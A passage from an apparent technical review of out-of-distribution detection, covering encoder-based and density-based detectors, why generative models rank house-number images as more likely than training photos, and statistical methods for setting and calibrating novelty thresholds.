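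*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also found that detection depends heavily on the encoder. With nearest neighbours, DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, beat other pretrained encoders by a wide margin on ImageNet tests. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four collections. The older problems persist with small networks. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) still reports poor results for the plain Mahalanobis score on similar-looking novelties with ResNet18, and improves them by adjusting the covariance.

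Detectors can still miss most novel images even with better encoders. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on the 655 stray images they had confirmed, using eight encoders, up to a version of DINOv3 with 6.7 billion parameters. A variant of Mahalanobis++ had the lowest miss rate on six of the eight encoders, and nearest neighbours on none. The lowest miss rate overall was 64.4%, for the relative variant on the large DINOv3, so even the best detector accepted almost two thirds of the novel images. The next-best encoder had a miss rate of 65.0%, a small difference given that the uncertainty with 655 images is up to 4 percentage points either way.

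On 14 older test collections, the best detector for EVA02-L missed between 1.2% and 48.2% of the novel images. Mahalanobis scores came first on seven of them, and nearest neighbours again came first on none. The new test is probably harder because annotators had mistakenly put each of its images into one of the 1,000 classes, so each looks like something familiar.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested encoders that map images and captions into the same space, which lets a detector compare an image with the names of the familiar classes and of other things. With SigLIP2-g, the best detector that used only the familiar names missed 71.8% of images from outside those classes. Adding about 19,600 names of things closely related to the familiar classes, generated by a language model, lowered this to 51.3%. Adding the correct names for the unfamiliar images lowered it to 6.0%.

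The feature space therefore contained enough information to separate most of the strays, but a score based only on familiar things failed to use it. A detector could not achieve the last result, however, because nobody has a list of novelties in advance. Even the 51.3% depends on the language model generating the right kinds of names, much as the CartPole3D detector depended on its designers choosing the right variables.

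## Can a density estimate replace the distance?

The detectors in the previous section mostly compare a new state with recorded states or with class averages. A density-based detector instead fits a probability distribution p to the experience and calls a new state x′ novel when

−log p(x′) > δ

Christopher Bishop proposed using a density estimate to detect novel inputs to neural networks in 1994. The Mahalanobis score is closely related, because for a single Gaussian density p(x), −log p(x) is half the squared Mahalanobis distance from x to the mean, plus a constant.

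Once the distribution is fitted, the detector can discard the record of past experience. It then evaluates one function per new state, however long that experience was, and does not need a function that compares two states.

Like the CartPole3D detector, it drops the minimum over individual states, so a rare state can count as novel even though it is in the record. An unrecorded state can also count as familiar. For example, a single Gaussian fitted to two equal clusters around −5 and 5 has its highest density at 0, where no states were recorded.

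### House numbers that look more likely than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that density can rank images the wrong way round. They trained Glow, a normalising flow, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. A flow f turns an image x into a list of equally many numbers that should follow a simple distribution p_Z, usually a Gaussian. The density of the image is then

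log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches the space around x.

The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher density. The model was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and new photographs from that collection averaged 3.464 bits. Photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection averaged 2.389. An image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 adds up to about 3,300 bits, and a typical house number is about 2^3300 times as dense as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Similarly, a model trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing (1.833 bits against 2.958). The same happened with two other types of generative model, and averaging five flows did not help. Images of a single flat colour had the highest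 density of all, at 0.589 bits.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured an AUROC of 5.5% for Glow on this task, far below chance. Reversing the score would give 94.5%, but this does not work in general. When they trained Glow on house numbers, the unreversed score detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 99.1%. When they trained it on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting photographs of faces was 52.9%, which is close to chance whether or not the score is reversed.

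Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variance. Suppose a model consists of 3,072 independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Data with the same mean and variance have an average log density of −½ per dimension, leaving out a constant, while data with half the variance have −¼. Over all dimensions, the narrower data's average log density is 768 higher, even though the model was not trained on them. Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed that greying images, which shrinks their variance, raises their density. Their derivation covers only flows whose volume term is the same for every image, and it uses an approximation they call crude.

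### The Gaussian shell

Another explanation is that the densest region of a high-dimensional distribution contains almost none of its samples. A standard Gaussian in D dimensions consists of D independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), which is highest at the origin. But ‖x‖² is a sum of D squares that average 1 each, so it has mean D and standard deviation √(2D). For D = 3,072, the standard deviation is about 78, so nearly every sample has a length between 53 and 58 and lies in a thin shell of radius √D ≈ 55.4. The density at the origin is e^1536, or about 10^667, times the density on the shell, yet samples practically never land near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. A ball with half the shell's radius has 1/2^3072 of the volume of a ball with the full radius.

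A flat-coloured image may therefore be like the origin: very dense, and nothing like a sample. The typical set consists of the states whose log density is close to the average. Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed a test based on it, which flags x when

|−log p(x) − H| > ε

where H is the entropy, the average of −log p over the distribution. For the Gaussian, the left side is half the difference between ‖x‖² and D. It is 1,536 at the origin and usually below 100 for a real sample, so the test easily flags the origin.

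The test uses only the density, so it misses some novel inputs. A vector with 55.4 in its first entry and 0 in all the others lies exactly on the shell and passes, although samples practically never have an entry that large. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the test can't detect novel data whose densities are distributed like those of familiar data. They also object that it labels whole batches of inputs, assuming each batch is all familiar or all novel, which is rarely true in practice.

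ReSCOPED, the diffusion-based detector that Barkley and colleagues compared with the Mahalanobis distance, uses a local version of typicality. It divides the squared length of the gradient of log p by the curvature of log p (the negative sum of its second derivatives). For a standard Gaussian this ratio is ‖x‖²/D, which is about 1 on the shell and 0 at the origin, so in that case the detector shares the blind spot. Other distributions give other values, so the detector learns which values are usual for familiar data and flags the rest.

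The shell does not fully explain why the house numbers had a higher density than the CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues looked at the two terms of Glow's density separately and found that p_Z was slightly lower for the house numbers, as it should be. The volume term caused the reversal. Yet a flow with a constant volume term still gave the house numbers a higher density.

### Neighbouring pixels

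Kirichenko and colleagues explain the volume term by the way each layer of such a flow works. The layer leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to predict the others. It then subtracts the prediction and multiplies the remainder by a scale factor. The volume term is the sum of the logarithms of these scale factors. When the prediction is better, the remainder is smaller, and the layer can scale it up more without making the output improbable. Images whose pixels are easy to predict from one another therefore get a high density.

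Adjacent pixels usually have similar colours, whatever the picture shows. A flow trained on images of clothing learns to predict each pixel from its neighbours, and this works equally well on handwritten digits. It works best on large patches of one colour, which are common in photos of house numbers and fill images of a single colour.

To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues made the layers predict one half of the image from the other. The flow could still predict digits it had never seen, because its first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half and the next layer used it. Narrowing the prediction network to limit the information it could carry made the clothing model assign lower likelihood to digits than to clothing. Narrowing also helped a model trained on faces, but that model still assigned slightly higher likelihood to house numbers than to faces.

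The flows had enough capacity to separate the datasets. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained one to give CIFAR-10 a high density and house numbers a low one, it did so, but it then gave faces about the same density as CIFAR-10. They also prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of novel images, there is a second density that matches the first on every training image and is arbitrarily high on the novel ones. Both fit the training data equally well, much as an arbitrary dissimilarity function can fit any set of verdicts. Ordinary training therefore cannot determine which one a flow learns, and the result depends on the network's design.

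### Perfect densities and the choice of coordinates

All these explanations attribute the problem to the model, but Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a better model would not fix it. They start from the premise that an observation's novelty does not depend on how it is described. A detector with unlimited data should therefore reach the same verdict on two descriptions that carry the same information, a requirement that densities do not meet.

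Suppose a state is a single number x between 0 and 1, with density 2x, and the detector uses this exact density. The probability of a value below t is t², so the 5% of states with the lowest density are those below 0.224.

Now someone records u = x² instead. A density is probability per unit of length, so the new density is the old one divided by the rate at which u changes with x:

p(u) = 2x / (du/dx) = 2x / 2x = 1

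Every value of u has the same density, so a density threshold can only flag all of them or none. The values of x below 0.224 still occur 5% of the time, as values of u below 0.05, but they no longer stand out as rare because every other interval of u of that length is equally likely. The typicality test also fails, because every state now has exactly the average log density.

With v = x⁴, the density becomes 2x / 4x³ = 1/(2x²), which is highest where x is smallest. The 5% of states with the lowest density are now those with x above 0.975. The three recordings contain the same information, because anyone can recover x from u or v.

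Le Lan and Dinh show that for almost any distribution and any chosen score, some continuous, reversible change of coordinates makes the density equal to that score. Requiring the data to follow a particular distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not help, because in two or more dimensions a change of coordinates can swap a point near the centre with one in the tail and leave the overall distribution unchanged. An encoder trained to produce Gaussian features can therefore put a familiar image in the tail.

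Changing the units of the coordinates multiplies all densities by the same factor. This leaves their ranking unchanged, so a threshold set to pass 95% of familiar states still flags the same states. In this respect, densities are safer than Euclidean distance. But the ranking can change if a change of coordinates stretches some regions more than others, such as the curve a camera uses to convert light into pixel values.

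### Fixing the reference

The usual reply is to measure probability against a second distribution q instead of volume. A density is the probability of a small region divided by its volume, and the volume depends on the coordinates. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the same in all coordinates because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. In the example, if q is uniform in x, the ratio is 2x. In terms of u, p is 1 and q is 1/(2x), so the ratio is still 2x and small values of x still count as rare.

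The ratio still depends on the choice of q. If q is uniform in u instead, the ratio is 1 everywhere. Le Lan and Dinh still prefer such ratios because q is an explicit guess about how novelties are distributed. Bishop had already interpreted a plain density threshold as a threshold on such a ratio with a uniform q. Rounding the data into bins and using the probability of each bin also removes the dependence on coordinates, but it requires choosing the bins.

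The best justification for a particular q is knowledge of how the novelties are distributed. If a broken sensor returns readings spread evenly over its range, a uniform q in the sensor's own units is right, and the plain density in those units is the correct score. For photographs, nobody has a distribution of all possible novelties, so people fix an encoder and measure volume in its feature space. The justification for this is empirical and covers only the kinds of novelty that someone has tested. Le Lan and Dinh warn that even features containing only relevant information can be rearranged to give any ranking. A trained encoder does give one definite ranking, but its training objective may have had nothing to do with novelty.

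### Densities over features

A simple density over features is a mixture with one Gaussian per class. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) fits such a mixture to the features of a trained classifier and uses −log of the total density as the novelty score. To limit feature collapse, it trains the encoder with residual connections and spectral normalisation. It measures uncertainty between known classes separately, from the classifier's own output, because the mixture that best describes the features may not be the one that best separates the classes.

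This differs from the class-based Mahalanobis score mainly in how it treats class frequency. Each Gaussian is weighted by its class's share of the data, so a class with a hundredth as many images as another adds log 100 ≈ 4.6 more to its members' scores than the other does. The memory required depends on the covariances. If each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had its own matrix over 2,048 features, the matrices would take up about 17 gigabytes, more than the training vectors. They also could not be inverted without some correction, because each would be estimated from only about 1,300 images.

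*OCCUQ* (2025) applies the same method to networks that predict which parts of a three-dimensional space are occupied. Each small cube of space has its own feature vector, so the detector can locate the unfamiliar part of a scene. Fitting the mixture takes one pass over the training data.

Nearest-neighbour detectors estimate a density too. If the k-th nearest of n stored vectors is at distance r, a ball of radius r around the new vector contains a share k/n of the data, which gives the estimate

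p(z) ≈ k / (n · V · rᵈ)

where d is the number of dimensions and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Taking logarithms, −log p(z) is d · log r plus a constant. Ranking by distance to the k-th neighbour and ranking by this density therefore give the same order. With k = 1, the framework's minimum rule ranks states by a very noisy density estimate that rests on one neighbour. With 768 features, a neighbour 1% farther away means an estimated density about 2,000 times lower, so the density values themselves mean little. The link also exposes these detectors to Le Lan and Dinh's objection, since the threshold that lets 95% of familiar images pass flags roughly the 5% with the lowest estimated density.

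### Tests on representations

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on features from an EfficientNet trained to classify ImageNet. The AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 rose from 6.0% on pixels to 73.3% on the features. Each feature vector had 1,792 numbers, more than half as many as an image, so the lower dimension probably isn't the main reason for the improvement.

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) replaced the flow with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise step by step and can be used to calculate a density. The diffusion model still assigned too high a density to house numbers when it was trained on pixels, but it ranked them correctly when it was trained on features from a small classifier.

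Ding and colleagues then used ImageNet as the familiar data and averaged results over four collections of novel images. With a vision transformer trained on labels, the density reached an AUROC of 95.2%, against 92.5% for nearest neighbours, and missed 22.8% of novel images, against 39.2%. With DINOv2, the two methods had almost the same AUROC (93.2% and 93.1%). With ResNet50d, a convolutional network, the density scored lower, at 83.2% against 89.7%. The density had the higher AUROC on two of the nine encoders tested. Ding and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks need a bigger density model because their feature vectors are larger. The comparison slightly favoured nearest neighbours, because they picked the best of ten values of k for that method but used the same settings for the density throughout.

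In the same work, density models that fitted familiar features more accurately also detected novelty better. This is encouraging because a better fit to pixels does not reliably improve detection. Speed is not an obstacle either, since training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card, which then scored 1,500 feature vectors a second.

In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhuyan (2026) compared density estimates with nearest-neighbour distances on the same three encoders, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The table gives AUROC in per cent. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage.

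| Encoder | Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Density | 97.7 | 84.1 | 90.7 |
| CLIP | Nearest neighbours | 93.0 | 91.1 | 92.1 |
| DINOv2 | Density | 86.8 | 96.4 | 56.9 |
| DINOv2 | Nearest neighbours | 97.8 | 97.6 | 86.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Density | 76.2 | 77.0 | 98.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbours | 97.0 | 77.5 | 93.6 |
| All three | Combined density | 95.1 | 94.2 | 96.3 |

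Nearest neighbours beat the density estimate in seven of the nine direct comparisons, though one of those wins was by only half a point. The density estimate's worst result, 56.9% for DINOv2 on corrupted images, is not clearly a failure, because whether a corrupted image should count as novel depends on the application. A blurred photograph of a cat is a new observation of a familiar thing, so it should raise an alarm when the goal is to monitor the camera but not when it is to count cats. DINOv2's training also discourages it from encoding such damage.

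The combined score works as follows:

1. For each encoder, find the share of familiar images whose density is as low as the new image's or lower.
2. Take the smallest of these shares.
3. Flag the image if that number is below a threshold set on held-out familiar images.

A similar step first merges two versions of each encoder's features. Bhuyan proves that the minimum detects at least as many novelties as any single encoder at the same threshold. But three independent tests at 5% each would raise false alarms on about 14% of familiar images, so the threshold must drop to about 1.7%, and the guarantee no longer applies. The combination does worse than CLIP alone on house numbers.

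The gap widens when CIFAR-100 is the familiar data. The combined density then reaches an AUROC of 80.6% on house numbers, against 90.3% for CLIP alone. The other two encoders, DINOv2 and ResNet-50, give many house numbers a density typical of familiar photographs, and their AUROCs are 64.2% and 51.9%.

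## How can the threshold be set?

Distances and density estimates both give an input a novelty score, but someone still has to choose the threshold above which the input counts as novel. Most of the results above use a percentile rule, which sets the threshold so that 95% of a set of familiar inputs score below it.

The detector must not have stored these inputs. With k = 1, every stored image is at distance 0 from itself, so a threshold calculated from the stored images would be 0 and practically every new image would count as novel. Calibrating on training data can also cause problems for other detectors. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports false alarms at 1.94 times the intended rate, which would turn an intended 5% into nearly 10%, and attributes the excess to drift between training and test data.

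The number of calibration inputs also matters. According to a bound in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), if a threshold is set for a 5% false-alarm rate using 1,000 independent familiar inputs, the true rate is at most 9.3%, with 95% confidence. With 10,000 inputs, the limit falls to 6.4%. The typical error is much smaller than the bound allows.

The percentile rule sets the false-positive rate but doesn't limit misses. A detector that ignores its input and outputs random numbers also passes 95% of familiar inputs, and it misses 95% of novel ones. As *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out, familiar data is enough to choose a tolerable false-positive rate, but trading it off against misses requires novel data.

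Some benchmarks instead use the anomalies to set the threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for reinforcement learning, sets it low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies and reports the share of normal inputs above it. Sun and colleagues use the same name, "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", for a measure in which the roles of familiar and novel are swapped. The benchmark's rule is useful for comparing detectors, but nobody can apply it to novelties they have not yet encountered.

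### Extrapolating the tail

A set of 3,000 scores from familiar inputs is enough to set a threshold for a false-positive rate of 5% or 1%, but not one in 100,000, because the set probably contains no score that rare. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, offers a way to extrapolate to such low rates.

Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett theorem, concerns the maximum of n independent draws from one distribution. Suppose that the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled for each n, settles into a stable distribution as n grows. If that distribution is not concentrated on a single value, it belongs to one of three families, whatever the original distribution was. Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, give the general form:

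G(z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ is the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet family, which suits data with heavy tails. As ξ approaches 0, the formula becomes the Gumbel family, which covers the maxima of Gaussian data. A negative ξ gives the reversed Weibull family, whose largest possible value is μ − σ/ξ.

In the CartPole3D work, Boult, Windesheim and colleagues fit an ordinary Weibull distribution to the 100 most extreme readings of each variable. For x above μ, the probability of a reading below x is 1 − exp(−((x − μ)/σ)^ξ). Solving for the x at which this probability equals p gives the threshold:

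δ = μ + σ(−ln(1 − p))^(1/ξ)

Suppose the fit gives μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and ξ = 1.5, and p is 0.99. Then −ln(0.01) is 4.605, raising it to the power 1/1.5 gives 2.77, and δ is 2 + 0.5 × 2.77 = 3.38. The detector adds up the probabilities and compares the total with 0.99, without computing δ. The formula is for anyone who wants δ itself.

The 0.99 applies only to the fitted tail. One per cent of 100 extreme readings is one reading, so this threshold would flag about one normal reading among all those from which the 100 came. If each of the 3,000 trials contributed one reading per variable, the false-positive rate would be one in 3,000 for each variable and up to about 2% for all 64 together.

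### Does the theorem support a Weibull?

Which of the three families fits the maxima of a dissimilarity depends on its upper tail. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues argue that only the reversed Weibull can apply, because a dissimilarity cannot be below 0, but that bound constrains the smallest values. An exponential variable, for instance, is never negative, yet its maxima follow the Gumbel family, as do those of the squared Mahalanobis distance of Gaussian features. The group partly concedes this, writing that variables without an obvious upper limit, such as velocity, might suit another family better, and that they used the Weibull throughout for simplicity.

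The paper also wrongly states that ξ is negative, but its formula for δ needs a positive ξ. With ξ = −1.5 in the example, the supposed probability of novelty would fall as readings became more extreme, from 30% at a reading of 3 to 12% at 4. The negative sign belongs to the general form above. Vignotto and Engelke convert that form's shape ξ to a Weibull exponent of −1/ξ, so a general shape of −0.5 corresponds to an exponent of 2. The sign error is probably a slip in the write-up, because the group fitted the curves with the SciPy library, whose Weibull functions accept only positive shapes.

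A further problem is that the theorem describes the maxima of many separate samples, whereas the 100 largest readings all come from one. Vignotto and Engelke point out, about a different detector, that values above a high level call for another distribution, the generalized Pareto. If a share ζ of the scores lies above a level u, the threshold for a false-positive rate q is

δ = u + (s/ξ)·((ζ/q)^ξ − 1)

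where s is a scale. Suppose 100 of 3,000 scores lie above u = 2, s is 0.5 and the target is one false positive in 100,000. With ξ = −0.1, the threshold is 4.8. With ξ close to 0 it is 6.1, and with ξ = 0.1 it is 8.3. An estimate of ξ from 100 scores has a standard error of about 0.1, so all three values are compatible with the same data. The theory gives the form of the tail, but the data may not be enough to locate the threshold.

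A Weibull curve can still fit such a tail well, because the exponential is a special case of it. Its success in CartPole3D suggests that it fit those variables well, though the theorem does not guarantee a good fit.

### A boundary for each recorded state

The Extreme Value Machine, the classifier in the handwriting experiment, applies the theory to minima, where the bound at 0 does help. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, start from a training point xᵢ and take half its distance to each of the nearest points from other classes. They fit a Weibull distribution to these half-distances, with scale λᵢ and exponent κᵢ, and calculate the probability that a new input x′ belongs with xᵢ:

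Ψᵢ(x′) = exp(−(‖xᵢ − x′‖/λᵢ)^κᵢ)

The input is novel if this probability is below a limit θ for every training point. With λᵢ = 2, κᵢ = 3 and θ = 0.5, any input within 1.77 of xᵢ is familiar. For a point deep inside its class, with λᵢ = 10 and the same κᵢ and θ, the radius is 8.8. In the framework's terms, this is the minimum rule with the dissimilarity (‖xᵢ − x′‖/λᵢ)^κᵢ and the threshold −ln θ. The dissimilarity is asymmetric because the scale always belongs to the recorded state.

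Rudd and colleagues choose θ by repeatedly leaving some known classes out of training and treating them as novel. This takes misses into account, but only for novelties that resemble the omitted classes. Vignotto and Engelke object that the method gives no control over false positives.

The main objection to setting thresholds from half-distances is that the distances between known classes carry no information about unknown ones. Suppose three classes lie on a line at 0, 2 and 100. Points in the last class have half-distances of about 49, so a new class at 70 counts as familiar, although it is 30 away from the nearest recorded point. An input at −1.5 may count as novel, because the half-distance at 0 is only 1. The method also needs at least two labelled classes, which a robot with only an unlabelled record of past scenes does not have.

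### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a form of the percentile rule that comes with an exact guarantee and works with any novelty score:

1. Split the familiar inputs into a training set and a calibration set of n inputs.
2. Build the detector from the training set only.
3. Compute the novelty score of every calibration input.
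4. Compute the new input's score and count the calibration scores that are at least as high.
5. Calculate p = (1 + count)/(n + 1).
6. Flag the input if p is at most α, the false-positive rate chosen beforehand.

If 19 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score, the p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.02. The detector flags the input at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.01.

The probability of flagging a familiar input is at most α, because a familiar input is one more draw like the calibration inputs and its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. This holds for any encoder, distance or shape of the scores. A poor detector has the same guarantee but misses more novel inputs. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 calibration inputs, whereas extreme value theory would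 extrapolate from fewer.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate with a particular set can be higher than α. Bates and colleagues show that with 100 calibration inputs and α = 0.1, the rate has a non-negligible chance of exceeding 0.15. With 1,600 inputs, it is very unlikely to exceed 0.12. They also derive stricter p-values that are valid for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 inputs and a share of 10%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, so the detector misses more novel inputs.

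### When the calibration data is not representative

The ranking argument requires exchangeability. *WATCH* (2025), a method for monitoring deployed systems, defines this as the joint distribution staying the same when the data are reordered in any way. Successive video frames violate it, as do images from a warehouse whose lighting changes with the seasons.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a remedy for cases where what counts as normal stays the same but some normal inputs become more common. Each calibration score gets a weight equal to the input's density in deployment divided by its density in the calibration data. If night scenes make up 20% of the calibration images but 80% of the images in deployment, a night image has weight 4 and a day image 0.25. The exact guarantee requires the true weights, which people usually have to estimate.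 The method also fails if the calibration set has no night images, because there are then no night scores to weight.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that novel items hidden in the calibration set usually make the detector too cautious. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration inputs are novel and have the highest scores. With α = 0.02, the threshold lies near the 20th-highest score, so the detector flags almost no familiar inputs but catches only about 40% of similar novelties. If the hidden items have low scores, the false positive rate can exceed α.

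Deleting the highest-scoring inputs without checking them also removes unusual but familiar inputs, which makes false positives more common than intended. Bashari and colleagues have a person label the highest-scoring inputs (for example, the top 50), then delete only the confirmed novelties. In their experiments, this caught more novelties, particularly at low α.

### When most inputs are familiar

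A detector with a low false-positive rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 inputs are novel, and the detector catches 90% of them at a false-positive rate of 5%. It raises 900 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. For 90% of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%.

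The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. In the example, with α = 0.1 and about 1,000 flagged inputs, the cut-off is 1,000 × 0.1/100,000 = 0.001, close to the 0.1% above. The procedure can be used without knowing beforehand how many inputs are novel, but the detector needs at least 999 calibration inputs to produce p-values that small.

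All the p-values depend on one calibration set, so unusually low calibration scores make every new input look more novel. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works on average despite this dependence. In a demonstration on the Shuttle data set, Hennhöfer and colleagues set the limit on the share of false alarms at 20%. The measured share was 18%, and the detector found 99% of the anomalies.

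The proof does not cover p-values calculated with weights or p-values adapted to each input's surroundings. For the adapted p-values, *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) restores the guarantee with a more complex correction. The ordinary procedure is also too strict when many inputs are novel. In *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection*, Gao and Roquain (2026) estimate the share of familiar inputs and relax the cut-off accordingly.

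### Evidence over time

False alarms also accumulate over time. With a 1% false-alarm rate per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 200-step episode is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, if the steps are independent. Neighbouring steps usually resemble each other, so false alarms cluster and the real chance is lower. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a per-step rate of about one in 20,000, and the detector would then miss most modest changes.

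The alternative is to combine weak evidence from many steps. The CartPole3D detector does this with its summed abnormality probabilities, one number per step. It summarises an episode's numbers by their mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ, and compares them with the values for normal episodes, μₙ and σₙ, through the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Gaussians:

KL = ln(σₙ/σₜ) + (σₜ² + (μₜ − μₙ)²)/(2σₙ²) − ½

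If the mean rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and both standard deviations are 0.05, KL is 0.5. A single step at 0.15 would be unremarkable, because it is only one standard deviation above the normal mean. But a normal episode with 40 independent steps typically has a KL of about 0.025, so an episode with a KL of 0.5 stands out. A fall in the mean to 0.05 also gives a KL of 0.5, so unusually calm episodes count as novel too. The group wanted this because some novelties may reduce collisions.

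No early alarms occurred in 360 runs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.8% per run. The normal part of each run was short, and the method has no formula for the false-alarm rate over a longer period.

Conformal martingales can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. They work like a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values will be small. In one version, each p-value multiplies the capital by 0.5/√p, so p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and p = 1 halves it. If every input is familiar and the p-values are independent and uniform, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the stream. If the alarm is set at 100, three p-values of 0.01 in a row are enough to raise it, and so are eleven of 0.1, though no single one of them would be.

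P-values that share one fixed calibration set do not strictly meet the independence condition, and the errors can be large. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% instead of 5% when there are three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs and both sets are large.

The capital also shrinks during a long run of familiar inputs. Its logarithm falls by about 0.19 per step on average, so after 1,000 steps the detector would need about 120 p-values of 0.01 to bring the capital back to 1. The software by Hennhöfer and colleagues includes a version that restarts the betting to avoid this. No such test can detect a change that leaves the p-values uniform, and *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that even a drastic change can leave them uniform.

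### Is this the threshold of the definition?

The δ in the definition was meant to express how different a state must be to count as new for the task. Percentile, extreme-value and conformal methods instead set the threshold by how unusual a score is among the scores of familiar states.

Suppose a robot works in a warehouse where 99% of the shelves' normal shifts are below 3 cm. A statistical threshold set at the 99th percentile would be 3 cm. If the robot can cope with shifts of up to 20 cm, nearly all the alarms will be irrelevant to its task. If its gripper fails at 1 cm, the threshold is too high. A steadier floor that halved the shifts would also halve the threshold, even though the task had not changed.

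Recalibrating a statistical threshold can also make a familiar state novel, which cannot happen with a fixed threshold. As the record grows, familiar inputs lie closer to their nearest neighbours, so a threshold set at the 95th percentile of these distances falls. An input at distance 3 is familiar when the threshold is 4 but novel once the threshold falls to 2, unless the record has since gained something similar.

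Ordinary variation still limits how low the threshold can usefully be set. No threshold can reliably detect differences smaller than the noise in the score from a single input, even if those differences matter for the task. Above that level, the task's tolerance should determine the threshold, but a tolerance of 20 cm does not correspond to any fixed distance in a feature space. Someone would have to label pairs of states as equivalent or different for the task and look for a distance that separates them. *ASAT* (2025) collects human judgments on individual inputs during deployment, but it uses them to adjust the detector while keeping the false-positive rate below a chosen limit, so its threshold is still statistical.

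## Can the dissimilarity be derived from the task and its dynamics?

Canaan, Menzel and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-Creativity*, give an example of a point that is far from earlier points but predictable from them. The recorded points are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), and the new point is (10, 100). Its nearest recorded neighbour is 91 away, while each recorded point is within 5.1 of another, so a distance-based detector would flag it as novel. But all five points lie on the curve y = x², so a system that had fitted this curve to the first four would have predicted the fifth exactly.

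A point can also look familiar by distance but not fit the curve. For example, (3, 5) is only 1.4 from (2, 4), but the curve predicts 9 at x = 3, which is 4 too high.

Canaan and colleagues call the distinction "didactic only". A distance amounts to a simple model in which points far from the record are improbable, and a fitted model amounts to a distance between suitable features. For instance, an encoder that computes y − x² maps all five points to 0. The fit also relies on an assumption, because the curve y = x² + c·x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) passes through the four recorded points for any c but predicts 100 + 5,040c at x = 10.

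In this framework, the dissimilarity should depend on the task, but the features of an ordinary image classifier are unrelated to a robot's goal. For an agent that acts, the dissimilarity can be built from the task's rewards and from how one state leads to the next.

### Bisimulation metrics

A bisimulation metric uses both. Two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves close. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, give the formula, which goes back to work by Norm Ferns and colleagues in 2004:

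d(x, y) = max over actions a of [ |r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + γ·W(P(x, a), P(y, a)) ]

Here r(x, a) is the reward for action a in state x, and P(x, a) is the probability distribution over the next states. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance d between matched states over all ways of matching the probability in the two distributions. Although d appears on both sides of the equation, only one d satisfies it.

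Suppose x gives a reward of 1, y gives 0.8, and each state always leads back to itself. With γ = 0.9, the formula becomes

d = 0.2 + 0.9d

so d = 2. An agent that stays in x forever collects a discounted total of 10, and one in y collects 8, so the distance here equals the difference between the totals. In general, the difference between the best achievable totals from two states is never larger than d.

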